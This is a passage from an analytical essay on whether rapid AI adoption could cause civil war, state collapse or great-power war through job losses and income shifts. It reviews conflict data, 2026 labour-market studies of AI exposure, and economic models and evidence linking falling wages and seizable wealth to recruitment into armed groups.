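# Economic and Political Upheaval from Rapid AI Adoption as a Cause of War and State Instability

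## How economic upheaval is supposed to lead to war

Artificial intelligence (AI), software that can do work that until recently required a human mind, may change who earns money and who holds power. Most public worry about this concerns jobs, but a more distant worry is that the disruption could lead to organised violence, whether civil war, the collapse of a government, or war between great powers. Great powers are the few states strong enough to fight any other state in a major war. In practice, these are the United States, China and Russia, and some writers add India.

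The argument that economic upheaval leads to war draws on older research, nearly all of which predates modern AI. Economists who study civil war ask what makes a person join a rebel army. Historical sociologists ask why governments that seemed stable, such as the French monarchy in the 1780s, collapsed. Scholars of international relations ask why states fight when power shifts between them. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) complains that writing on AI risk tends to skip the steps between cause and catastrophe. Chin illustrates a "second-order effect", an unintended consequence of an earlier effect, with mass unemployment from automation followed by political instability and societal breakdown, a sequence that would involve many intermediate steps.

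### The chain

Spelled out, the claim has five links:

1. AI adoption changes incomes and power. Some workers lose wages or jobs, the owners of AI systems gain, and some states pull ahead of others.
2. The change creates grievance, opportunity or fear.
3. Institutions such as courts, elections, welfare systems and treaties fail to absorb the strain.
4. Organised violence follows.
5. Some of that violence escalates to a war between great powers or to the use of nuclear weapons.

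Grievance is anger at a loss that people think unfair. Opportunity means that people have less to lose or more to gain by fighting, whether or not they feel wronged. Fear is the expectation that a rival will soon be strong enough to dictate terms. These causes need different remedies, because payments to displaced workers might calm a grievance but would not ease the fear of a government whose rival is pulling ahead in AI.

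The third link needs the most explanation, because economic loss is common and war is rare. Fighting destroys things that both sides want, so both usually do better to strike a bargain, and scholars have called the failure to do so the central puzzle about war. *Great power conflict*, a profile by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, takes five explanations from the economist Chris Blattman. Leaders may gain from a war while others bear the losses. They may want revenge, glory or status. They may not know how strong the other side is, or may misjudge it. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which no deal will last because one side is growing stronger. An account of AI-driven war needs at least one of these explanations, since greater poverty or anger is not enough to explain it.

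Some evidence suggests that institutions absorb strain. *Political violence in democracies: An introduction* (2025), which opens a special issue of the *Journal of Peace Research*, treats it as well established that democracies have less political violence than autocracies, and adds that this has led scholars to overlook the violence that does occur in democracies. Democracies also tend to be richer than autocracies, so the comparison alone cannot show that elections and courts reduce political violence.

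### Three routes

In the most familiar account, job losses and falling wages lead to civil conflict. AI takes over tasks, so employers need fewer people, and wages fall or jobs disappear. People then give up less income by joining an armed group; economists call this lost income the opportunity cost of fighting. If income now flows to a few assets, such as mines, data centres or the state treasury, seizing them also becomes more profitable, which strengthens what economists call the prize motive. Both mechanisms require an armed group that is ready to recruit. Rich countries generally lack such groups, so conflict there would have to start with protests and riots.

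A government can also fall without a rebel army defeating it. It can gradually lose legitimacy, the belief among citizens and officials that it has the right to be obeyed, until tax collectors, soldiers and judges stop cooperating. AI could contribute by shrinking tax revenue from wages or by leaving educated people without the positions they trained for. It could also end rulers' dependence on the population's work, which would give them less reason to keep people content. On this route, the trouble starts among officials and professionals more than among the poor, and the violence comes late, when factions fight over a state that has already stopped functioning.

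Shifts in national power could lead to interstate war even without unemployment. 80,000 Hours lists three advantages that a country leading in AI might gain over its rivals. Its economy could grow at an unprecedented rate if AI did most jobs. Its armed forces could gain new weapons, better intelligence, and perhaps the ability to track or disable an enemy's nuclear arsenal. It could also win allies by sharing the technology selectively. A government that expects a rival to gain these advantages may prefer to attack before that happens, or may race to gain them first. 80,000 Hours cites American export controls on advanced chips as a sign of existing tension, but it also sees real opportunities for cooperation and regards escalation as far from certain. Because this route starts with the great powers, it takes fewer steps to reach the worst outcomes than the domestic routes do.

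The routes can also combine. Leaders in trouble at home may provoke a conflict abroad, a civil war may draw in foreign troops, and a collapsing state may lose control of its nuclear weapons.

The argument from economic upheaval does not depend on military use of AI. It is separate from accounts of AI and war that concern autonomous weapons, accidents, and AI systems that advise commanders. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, an American U-2 reconnaissance plane strayed into Soviet airspace by mistake. Soviet fighters went up to intercept it, and nuclear-armed American fighters took off to protect it. A similar error, or a fault in an AI system that helps run a nuclear arsenal, could start a war even with full employment.

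### Existential risk factors

Some of the interest in this argument comes from people who study existential risks, which threaten to destroy humanity or its long-term potential. A recession or a typical civil war does not do that, but it could matter indirectly, as what the philosopher Toby Ord calls an "existential risk factor" in *The Precipice* (2020). EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* summarises the term as anything that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe, while a security factor lowers that probability.

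Ord explained the reasoning in 80,000 Hours' *#72*, a podcast interview from 2020. One can divide the total risk by its direct causes, such as asteroids or engineered pandemics. One can also ask how far the total would fall if some condition vanished:

contribution of a factor = total risk as things stand − total risk without the factor

This approach is modeled on public health, where researchers ask how much illness would disappear if nobody smoked. Ord's main example was war between great powers, which Ord guessed accounts for about a tenth of all existential risk this century. Contributions measured this way overlap, so they need not add up to the total. For example, if great-power war and an arms race make each other worse, ending either one also removes some of the harm of the other.

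Economic upheaval is a possible cause of great-power war. The closest case Ord discussed is climate change, described in the interview as a stressor on national and international relations that uses up the capacity to solve other problems. A government struggling with mass unemployment might likewise have little attention left for arms control. *The Precipice* also names global economic stagnation as a risk factor and suggests that prosperity may reduce risk. AI could bring both fast growth and mass dislocation, so these classifications do not establish whether it would raise or lower risk.

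Tension between great powers can raise existential risk even if war never breaks out. *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* (poppinfresh, 2022) separates three pathways: tension that worsens other risks, a war that causes the catastrophe directly, and a war that leaves civilisation too weak to survive the next disaster. Tension can block agreements and speed up the development of weapons, but it can also speed up defences, and the post leaves the net effect open. The post also notes that no past war has come close to ending humanity, and that the world recovered surprisingly quickly even from the World Wars.

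Ord gave two reasons to be wary of such arguments. First, almost everything bears on existential risk somehow, so people can use the concept to justify working on whatever they already cared about. Second, probabilities multiply, so two independent events with a chance of one in 100 each will coincide one time in 10,000. If, for illustration, each of the last four links in the chain held one time in five, given the link before it, upheaval would end in great-power or nuclear war in one case out of 625. The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, added that extra detail makes a story seem more likely but actually makes it less likely.

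Multiplying the probabilities of the links in a single causal chain can also understate the risk of war. Upheaval could lead to war by several routes, and the links are probably correlated, since a government that handles unemployment badly may well handle a foreign crisis badly. Wars also happen for reasons unrelated to AI, so upheaval counts as a risk factor if it makes them even somewhat more frequent.

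### What counts as a civil war, and how many there are

Any claim about more frequent wars needs a baseline count, which usually comes from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) at Uppsala University in Sweden. UCDP defines a state-based armed conflict as a contest over government or territory in which armed force between two parties, at least one of them the government of a state, causes at least 25 battle-related deaths in a calendar year. It classifies a conflict as a war if it causes at least 1,000 such deaths in a year. A conflict is interstate if both main parties are governments, and civil if a government fights a domestic group. UCDP counts civilians killed in crossfire or bombardment as battle-related deaths, but records the deliberate killing of civilians by an armed group separately, as one-sided violence.

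These rules can leave some effects of economic upheaval out of the conflict count. The threshold applies to each pair of opponents, so if a government fights two rebel groups separately and each fight kills 20 people, neither is recorded as a conflict. The *UCDP/PRIO Armed Conflict Dataset Codebook* (Pettersson, 2026) limits the data to organised opposition with planned political campaigns and excludes spontaneous violence. A wave of riots by unemployed workers would therefore not count, however large it was. UCDP covers violent political protest in a separate dataset, introduced in *New data on violent political protest in UCDP* (Bäckström, 2022). The conflict count also excludes governments that collapse without a fight.

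Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) gives the figures for 2025. The number of conflicts within states follows by subtraction.

| Organised violence in 2025 | Uppsala's figure |
|---|---|
| State-based conflicts | 65 |
| – between states | 8 |
| – within states | 57 |
| Conflicts that reached the level of war | 13 |
| Deaths in all organised violence | about 244,600 |
| – from one-sided violence against civilians | about 76,500 |
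| – from fighting between non-state groups | about 14,500 |

The numbers of state-based and interstate conflicts are both the highest since the series began in 1946. Russia's war against Ukraine killed at least 94,700 people, about 62 per cent of all battle-related deaths. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) places the 65 conflicts in 35 countries, somewhat under a fifth of the world's states. That share overstates the danger to a country at peace, because many of these conflicts have run for years and the yearly chance of a new one is much lower.

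Conflicts between states are rarer, but they rose from two in 2023 to four in 2024 and eight in 2025. *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (Bartlett, 2026) lists all eight, including India against Pakistan and Thailand against Cambodia. None was a direct conflict between any two of the United States, China and Russia. The number depends on the counting rules. *Global trends in armed conflict*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists six interstate conflicts in 2025, also double its figure for 2024.

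80,000 Hours counts about two wars between great powers per century over the past 500 years and none since 1945, although American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea. If the risk were a constant 2 per cent a year, 80 years would pass without such a war about one time in five. The absence of such wars since 1945 is therefore weak evidence that they have become less likely.

### Why correlation misleads

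Interstate conflict rose from 2023 to 2025 as AI spread through offices, but that timing is not evidence that AI caused the rise. The UCDP analyst Therese Pettersson told Bartlett that the data could not link the increase even to specific changes in American policy, and that the upward trend goes back a decade. PRIO, the Oslo institute that helps maintain the dataset, points to geopolitical rivalry, border disputes and regional escalation. The dataset records what the parties claim to be fighting over, but not why they fight.

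Poor countries have more civil wars, but this does not show that poverty causes war. War itself damages economies by destroying factories, closing roads and driving out workers. An expected war can also cause a slump before the fighting starts, because investors may leave early. A corrupt or weak government can produce both poverty and rebellion without either causing the other.

Researchers get round this with natural experiments, in which something outside the conflict changes people's incomes. Where most families live from rain-fed farming, a dry year makes them poorer. If fighting breaks out more often after dry years, the fighting cannot have caused the drought. As an invented example, suppose a drought cuts incomes by 5 per cent and raises the chance of conflict by 2 percentage points. Each 1 per cent of lost income then adds 0.4 points, provided that rain affects conflict only through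 income. Researchers can use world prices in the same way. A civil war in a small coffee-growing country barely moves the world price of coffee, so when the price falls, they can compare violence in districts that do and do not grow coffee.

The proviso about income is the weak point, because heavy rain also makes roads impassable for armies, and a change in an export's price alters government revenue as well as wages. These cases also differ from job loss caused by AI. A farmer can expect rain again after a dry year, but a translator or programmer whose work AI has taken over may never regain the old income. That worker also probably lives in a city, in a country with police, pensions and no recent civil war.

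## How large and how fast the economic shock has been so far

By late 2026, AI had not caused mass unemployment in the United States. Young people were finding it harder to get a first office job than a few years earlier, and AI may be part of the reason. Larger losses may follow, and much of economists' disagreement is about how soon.

### Jobs and wages across the economy

US unemployment stood at 4.0 per cent in November 2026, but hiring was weak. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that payrolls shrank by 6,000 that month, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. One month's figure can be misleading, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) had first put October's gain at 165,000. The unemployment rate fell in November because about 178,000 people left the labour force, and people who are not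 looking for work are not counted as unemployed.

Slow hiring can mean too few jobs or too few workers. The economist Dean Baker, quoted in Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), noted that net immigration was close to zero, so the recent average gain of 47,000 jobs a month was enough to keep unemployment from rising. AI is also a poor explanation for November's losses, because leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs, more than any other sector that Rainey lists, and current AI does little of the work in hotels and restaurants. Hourly wages rose 3 per cent over the year while prices rose 3.7 per cent, so the average hour's pay bought slightly less. But high inflation had begun before chatbots came into wide use.

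A better test for AI compares occupations by exposure, the share of their tasks that AI could do or speed up. Exposure alone does not predict job loss, since a translator who works twice as fast may lose clients or win more of them. Still, if AI were destroying jobs on a large scale, unemployment should have risen most among exposed workers. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review of the evidence by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports that unemployment since 2022 has risen slightly less among the most exposed fifth of workers (0.77 percentage points) than among the least exposed fifth (0.85 points).

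### The 19 per cent gap for young workers

Payroll records show a different pattern for people in their early twenties. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from ADP, the largest American payroll processor, to follow the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. Like SIEPR, they found no economy-wide displacement. Employment in the sample grew about 6 per cent after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

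Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew about 10 per cent in the other three. Had the exposed jobs kept pace, every 100 of them would have become 110. They became 89 instead:

shortfall = 1 − 89/110 ≈ 19 per cent

By the same measure the shortfall was 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

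The 19 per cent is a gap in employment between two groups of jobs, and it is much larger than the overall loss of work. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only about 2 per cent. A graduate who takes a job in a warehouse instead of a software firm widens the gap by lowering employment in one group and raising it in the other, without ever being unemployed. That graduate may well earn less and resent it, which matters for theories of revolt that start with disappointed professionals.

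Employment of young workers in exposed occupations fell because firms hired less. The rate at which young people left or lost their jobs fell at least as much in these occupations as elsewhere. The employment declines are concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks. Using records of how people use Anthropic's model Claude, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found flat or rising employment in occupations where AI mostly assists the worker. They suggest that AI replaces knowledge gained through practice less easily than knowledge that can be written down and taught, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer.

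### Did AI cause the gap?

In *Looking for the Ladder*, Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet raised three objections to the first version of the paper, from 2025.

Job advertisements in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT came out. Almost half of the fall in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, before OpenAI sold a version of ChatGPT with the data protection that large companies require. Firms could hardly have redesigned their work around the technology that quickly.

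The two economists instead blame interest rates, which the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, began raising sharply in March 2022. They consider information, finance and professional services especially sensitive to the cost of capital. These sectors employ about 38 per cent of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations, but fewer than 2 per cent of the least exposed workers.

Their last point is that a general hiring freeze can look as if it were aimed at young workers. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and employers stop all hiring for a year without dismissing anyone. The group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter, because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive. Older groups keep their size because younger colleagues age into them.

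In a reply, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) concede that the decline becomes noticeable only in 2024 once they control for changes that affect a whole firm, and that other causes explain at least part of the earlier fall. They still argue that interest rates do not explain the decline. The occupations most sensitive to rates, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure, and in the August revision of the paper, controlling for rate sensitivity changes the estimated decline in the most exposed fifth, relative to the least exposed, only from 17.9 to 17.8 points. The gap also kept widening long after rates peaked. On the ageing argument, they find a similar divergence among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that need no degree, where people start work at similar ages whether or not the job is exposed. Ageing explains why a hiring freeze hits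 the youngest group hardest, but not why hiring fell more in exposed jobs.

The paper itself reports two weaknesses that seem more serious. One is that controlling for the share of graduates in an occupation halves the estimate, from about 18 to 9 points. Something else, such as poor schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt educated entrants. Or AI may replace precisely what formal education teaches, in which case the control removes part of the effect it is supposed to isolate.

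The other weakness is that the gap is much smaller outside the ADP sample. From 2022 to 2024 it was about 13 points in ADP's payroll data and 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, where the margin of error includes zero. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23 and 21 points, so an effect on young office workers in those industries is more believable than one on young workers generally. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) call their results descriptive patterns in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the revision, and say they cannot tell from the data how much of the gap AI caused.

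### Missing jobs and announced layoffs

If AI mainly reduces hiring, its effect would show up as jobs that were never created. The Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, a non-profit that retrains workers, estimate that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have had if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

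Unlike the fall of 700,000, which is a count, the 1.5 million figure depends on the trend line. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall. RAISE US also exists to deal with this problem. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that it has more than $500 million to spend and that its partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic.

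Layoffs that employers blame on AI are far fewer. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 from May 2023 through October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. The count leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. Goldman's model put the net loss in AI-affected industries at about 11,000 jobs a month as of June. The count can also overstate AI's effect, because executives may prefer to attribute to AI cuts they would have made anyway. SIEPR notes that some firms seem to have cut jobs to free up cash for AI investment or to shed people hired during the pandemic.

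Announced job cuts that cited AI fell from 38,579 in May 2026 to 1,265 in October, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Goldman estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend. Those jobs end when the buildings are finished, and few of them will go to the customer service and marketing staff whose work Goldman sees shrinking.

### Denmark and the rest of Europe

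The evidence from Denmark is cleaner because the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard could link workers' AI use to detailed data on jobs and pay. They found that AI changed how people spent their working time but had no effect on their earnings or hours. Iscenko and Curto Millet describe these results as precise zeros, meaning the estimates are precise enough to rule out all but small effects. Employment of young workers fell in Denmark too, but the evidence did not point to AI as the cause.

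The Danish data end in 2024, when AI systems could do much less than they can now. A more recent Bank for International Settlements study of European firms, by Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues (2026), found that adopting AI raised productivity without reducing employment in the short run. British research cited by SIEPR finds less hiring of young workers in exposed jobs, which is closer to the pattern in the United States. European results so far give little support to the idea that AI has already left large numbers of people unemployed.

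### What forecasters expect

In most forecasts, the larger effect is still to come. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that Goldman's economist Joseph Briggs expects AI to displace up to 9 per cent of workers and slower hiring to reduce employment by a further 3 per cent. Briggs has put the number of displaced workers in the United States at 15 million over a decade. The 9 per cent estimate assumes that AI eventually raises productivity by 15 per cent. It has changed since August 2025, when Goldman's figure was 6 to 7 per cent, within a range of 3 to 14.

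The consultancy McKinsey expects fewer people to have to change occupations. In *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 11 million American workers may need to, with a range of 6 to 16 million depending on the pace of adoption. They think the economy could create more jobs over the decade than automation replaces, but that only one displaced worker in seven could move to a growing occupation with little or no retraining.

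AI companies have published higher numbers. Anthropic has set out three levels of disruption, and *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) reports that the loss in its title could come within four years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has spoken of unemployment reaching 20 per cent. All of these scenarios depend on how capable AI becomes and how employers use it, and we cannot yet tell from the data which is right.

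### How fast could it come?

In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, signed a statement calling for urgent preparation. They warned of an economic transformation that could be larger than the Industrial Revolution and far faster (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). The organisers include Brynjolfsson and the economist Anton Korinek, who is on leave at Anthropic. Korinek argues that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers but may have only a few years to adapt to AI. The warning is consistent with the finding of no widespread displacement, because it concerns AI far more powerful than firms have used so far.

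Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan responded to this kind of expectation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They agree that AI is transformative and improving quickly, but they think the economy will change only as fast as people and organisations do.

The economic gains from a new technology can lag years behind its adoption. SIEPR notes that firms bought personal computers heavily in the 1980s, but the gains appeared only in the late 1990s, after firms had bought new software, retrained staff and reorganised. Current surveys suggest a similar lag for AI. Eighty per cent of executives told the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta that AI had not yet changed their headcount or productivity. But 25 per cent of American workplaces now use AI, which Lichtenberg reports is 2.3 points more than firms had predicted six months earlier.

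An insurer may need ten years to rebuild its claims department around AI. A new competitor that starts with AI and a small senior staff has nothing to rebuild, and if it takes the insurer's customers, the claims jobs disappear anyway. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention early evidence that start-ups built around AI have smaller, more senior staffs than others. If such firms grow quickly, slow reorganisation inside established companies will protect fewer workers than it did when personal computers spread.

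### The same losses over three years and over twenty

Speed matters as well as size because labour markets replace lost jobs all the time. Suppose the 15 million workers in Goldman's estimate, 9 per cent of the workforce, are all laid off and each needs six months to find another job. The New York City Comptroller's *What Is Going on with NYC Jobs?* puts the layoff rate in New York State at 1.3 per cent of jobs a month in December 2025. That rate stands in here for normal turnover, though the national rate may differ somewhat.

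| 15 million displaced workers | Over 3 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Layoffs per month | about 417,000 | 62,500 |
| Share of the workforce per month | 0.25% | 0.04% |
| Increase over normal layoffs | about 19% | about 3% |
| Out of work at any one time | 2.5 million (1.5% of the workforce) | 375,000 (0.2%) |

Spread over twenty years, the losses would be hard to detect in the statistics. Over three years, they would raise unemployment from 4.0 to about 5.5 per cent, an increase comparable to a recession but well short of a collapse. The fast case is probably worse than the table implies, because people who lose similar jobs at the same time compete for the same vacancies. If the average search took a year instead of six months, 5 million would be out of work at once. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that displaced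 workers already take about five weeks longer to find a job, and that those aged 35 and over are hit hardest.

Retirement can also absorb job losses if they are slow. If careers last 40 years, about 2.5 per cent of an occupation retires each year, so employers could halve its workforce over twenty years without dismissing anyone, but could cut it by only 7.5 per cent over three. Slow cuts still harm the people who are never hired, as the ADP data suggest is already happening.

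An economic shock that moves faster than institutions can adapt is more dangerous than a larger one that gives them time, because those institutions would have to absorb the strain before it turned into political conflict. Parliaments need years to change a tax system or an unemployment scheme, and colleges need years to train a nurse.

A twenty-year average could hide several fast shocks. Briggs found that the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, held steady while the economy grew but dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, without recovering. Companies tend to automate when they need to cut costs. If AI follows this pattern, the calm of 2026 is a poor guide to the next recession, when the layoffs would come just as tax revenue fell. Goldman expects little change in 2027 and larger displacement in later years, according to *AI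 Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026).

### Poorer countries

Poorer countries are less exposed to AI, by current estimates. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2024 that AI could affect about 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies, 40 per cent in emerging markets and 26 per cent in low-income countries, where more people farm or work with their hands. The World Bank's *Jobs, AI, and Trade* (2025) also describes South Asia as less exposed, but identifies young, moderately educated workers in business services and information technology as vulnerable. Countries with low exposure can also miss the gains from AI. The United Nations Development Programme warned in *The Next Great Divergence* (2025) that AI could widen the gap between rich and poor countries, which had been narrowing for decades.

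A shock can spread abroad most directly through outsourced services. India and the Philippines sell back-office work, customer support and programming to foreign companies, and the last two are among the occupations in which employment of young Americans has fallen. A company that wants to avoid laying off its own staff can let a foreign contract lapse instead. The supplier country has no say in that decision and loses wages, tax revenue and foreign currency.

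Within months of ChatGPT's release, job postings for writing and coding on a large global freelancing platform fell 21 per cent relative to those for manual work, according to a study by Demirci and colleagues described in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Bottom Rung*. This figure covers only one platform and does not measure how much income any country lost.

AI could make up for such losses by helping local businesses, but it doesn't help all of them. SIEPR describes an experiment in Kenya in which less skilled entrepreneurs earned lower revenues and profits with an AI assistant than without one, because they followed generic advice that didn't suit their situation.

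Effects through goods exports are harder to predict. Countries that compete on low wages would lose their advantage if machines took over factory work, although chatbots do not do manual work. Countries that export copper and other metals may gain from data centre construction, at least until it slows.

Remittances, the money that migrants send home, equal roughly a quarter of national income in Nepal. They are probably safer from AI for now, because many migrants work in construction, farming and care, where current AI replaces few people. Immigration policy is the more immediate threat. Net immigration to the United States is close to zero, so there are fewer new migrants to send money home.

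The same loss of income would also do more harm in many of these countries, because their governments have less money for relief and some already have armed groups looking for recruits.

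## Falling wages, seizable wealth and recruitment into armed groups

Economists who study civil war often treat joining an armed group as a choice of occupation. A young man in a poor farming district can work for a wage or fight for a share of whatever the group takes, and he chooses whichever leaves him better off. This model leaves out hatred, loyalty and coercion, which matter in most wars. But it isolates what ordinary work pays and how much wealth there is to seize, both of which AI could change.

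### One recruit's decision

Suppose an armed group of N fighters wants to capture a prize worth V, such as a year's revenue from an oil province, and would share it equally. The group succeeds with probability q. A recruit gives up the wage w and accepts a personal cost k, which puts a money value on the risk of death, injury or prison. The recruit joins if

qV/N > w + k

The left side is the prize motive, and w is the opportunity cost of fighting. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 fighters have a 10% chance of winning $20 million, so each fighter's expected share is 0.1 × $20,000,000 / 1,000 = $2,000. Work pays $1,500 a year, and the personal cost of fighting is $700.

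| Situation | Gain from fighting | Cost of fighting | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $2,000 | $1,500 + $700 = $2,200 | Peace |
| Wages fall 20% | $2,000 | $1,200 + $700 = $1,900 | Fighting |
| Wages fall 20%; $200 for everyone who does not fight | $2,000 | $1,200 + $200 + $700 = $2,100 | Peace |
| Wages fall 20%; $200 for everyone, fighters included | $2,200 | $1,200 + $200 + $700 = $2,100 | Fighting |
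| Wages fall 10%; the prize grows 5% | $2,100 | $1,350 + $700 = $2,050 | Fighting |

The $200 payment restores peace only if people who fight lose it. If fighters keep it, it doesn't affect the choice between working and fighting. In the last row, neither the 10 per cent wage cut nor the 5 per cent larger prize would have been enough alone to make fighting worthwhile. The wage cut lowers the cost of fighting from $2,200 to $2,050, which is still above the original $2,000 gain. The larger prize raises the gain to $2,100, which is still below the original cost. People who worry about AI usually expect wages to fall and the prize to grow at the same time.

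People differ in their wages and courage, so a wage cut would lead some to join an armed group but not others. The formula also assumes that an armed group exists. Without one, q is close to zero.

### When wages and the prize move together

The same economic change often affects both wages and the wealth that fighters can seize. *Workers, Warriors, and Criminals* (Dal Bó and Dal Bó, working paper 2008, final version 2011) uses a model of an imaginary country to show which changes make fighting more attractive. The country has two industries. One, like oil extraction, uses a lot of capital for each worker, and the other, like coffee growing, uses a lot of labour. World markets set the prices of both goods. Anyone can leave work and live by seizing some of what the two industries produce, whether through petty theft or by joining a guerrilla army that taxes a valley.

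When the world price of oil rises, the oil industry expands and the coffee industry shrinks. For each unit of capital they release, coffee farms let go more workers than oil companies want to hire at the old wage, so wages fall and the return on capital rises. Looting then costs people less in lost wages, and there is more to take. More people loot, and the average haul shrinks as they get in each other's way, until looting and work pay the same again. When the price of coffee rises instead, wages go up and people return to work.

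The number of looters settles where

A / L_A = w / (rK + wL)

Here L_A is the number of looters, A the share of output they take, r the return on a unit of capital, K the amount of capital and L the number of people who could work. The right side is one worker's wage divided by what the country would earn if everybody worked. Multiplying it by L gives the labour share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers. In this model, any fall in the labour share draws more people into looting, whatever caused it.

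One of the paper's examples has 100 potential workers and sets A = L_A / (150 + L_A). In this example, a fall in the labour share from 58 to 54 per cent raises the number of looters from about 22 to about 35. The formula for A is invented, so only the direction of the change is informative.

In Dal Bó and Dal Bó's model, new technology that makes the capital-intensive industry more productive also increases conflict, even when it saves no labour. Labour-saving technology produces this result more easily. In one example, a 5 per cent improvement in the industry's productivity raises the country's total output, but larger improvements lower it because looting grows faster than production. If the improvement is large enough, even the owners of capital are worse off.

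Conflict can increase even when wages rise, because the wealth available to looters may grow by more. This can happen after a rise in the oil price in a version of the model where capital cannot move between industries, an assumption that fits the short run. Rising pay in an AI boom would therefore not rule out more conflict if the income of AI's owners rose much faster.

### Is AI a shock of this kind?

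The model predates modern AI, so applying it to AI takes some judgement. Software that replaces employees resembles an oil boom in that it shifts income from workers to owners, in this case the owners of chips, data centres and models. Software that makes workers more productive could have the opposite effect, especially in trades that employ many people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found flat or rising employment where people mostly use AI to assist their work, so both kinds of change may be under way.

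The effect also depends on whose wages fall. Dal Bó and Dal Bó stress that greater inequality leads to more conflict only when it lowers the relative pay of the kind of worker that armed groups use. Those groups mostly want young people who can march and carry a rifle, whereas current AI mainly affects office work. If programmers' pay fell while labourers' pay held steady, the labourers would have no new reason to fight. That could change if displaced clerks competed for jobs as drivers and builders, or if robots took those jobs.

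The theory applies only if fighting uses more labour, relative to capital, than the economy as a whole. Armed groups that relied on expensive equipment and few people would gain less from cheap recruits.

### Drought in Africa and coffee in Colombia

*Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict* (Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti, 2004) is the best-known test of the effect of falling wages on civil conflict. It uses rainfall in 41 sub-Saharan African countries from 1981 to 1999. Farmers in the median country irrigated 1 per cent of the cropland, so a dry year cut incomes. Ten per cent more rain than the year before added about half a percentage point to economic growth.

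Using only the variation in growth that rainfall explained, they estimated that a five-percentage-point fall in growth raised the chance of civil conflict the following year by more than 12 percentage points. That is an increase of nearly half, since civil conflict, as UCDP defines it, was under way in 27 per cent of the country-years they studied.

That effect is very large, but the estimate relies on rainfall, which explains little of the variation in African growth. The F-statistic, the usual measure of how strong this link is, is 4.5, below the common rule-of-thumb minimum of 10. Ciccone disputed the finding on other grounds in a comment also titled *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*. Rainfall tends to return to its average, so a sharp drop may mean only that the previous year was unusually wet, and Ciccone argued that higher rainfall goes with more conflict. Miguel and Satyanath replied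 in *Understanding Transitory Rainfall Shocks, Economic Growth and Civil Conflict* that Ciccone had used faulty code and outdated conflict data. The disagreement is a reason not to rely on the exact figure.

Even if the figure is right, it does not show that people fought because they lost wages. The political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin argue that poor countries have more civil wars because their governments have weak armies and few roads. A drought that empties the treasury makes rebels more likely to win, so it raises q while lowering w. Miguel and colleagues regard the two explanations as complementary and could not separate them. They were also surprised to find that growth shocks had much the same effect in richer and more democratic African countries as in the others.

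There is more detailed evidence of the wage mechanism from Colombia, where left-wing guerrillas had fought the government since the 1960s and landowners and drug traffickers had formed paramilitary armies against the guerrillas. *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict* (Dube and Vargas 2008, a draft of an article published in 2013) compared about 900 municipalities between 1988 and 2005. World coffee prices fell by 68 per cent from 1997 to 2003. Relative to places that grew no coffee, this fall led to 4 per cent more guerrilla attacks, 7 per cent more paramilitary attacks, 8 per cent more clashes and 6 per cent more casualties in the average coffee municipality.

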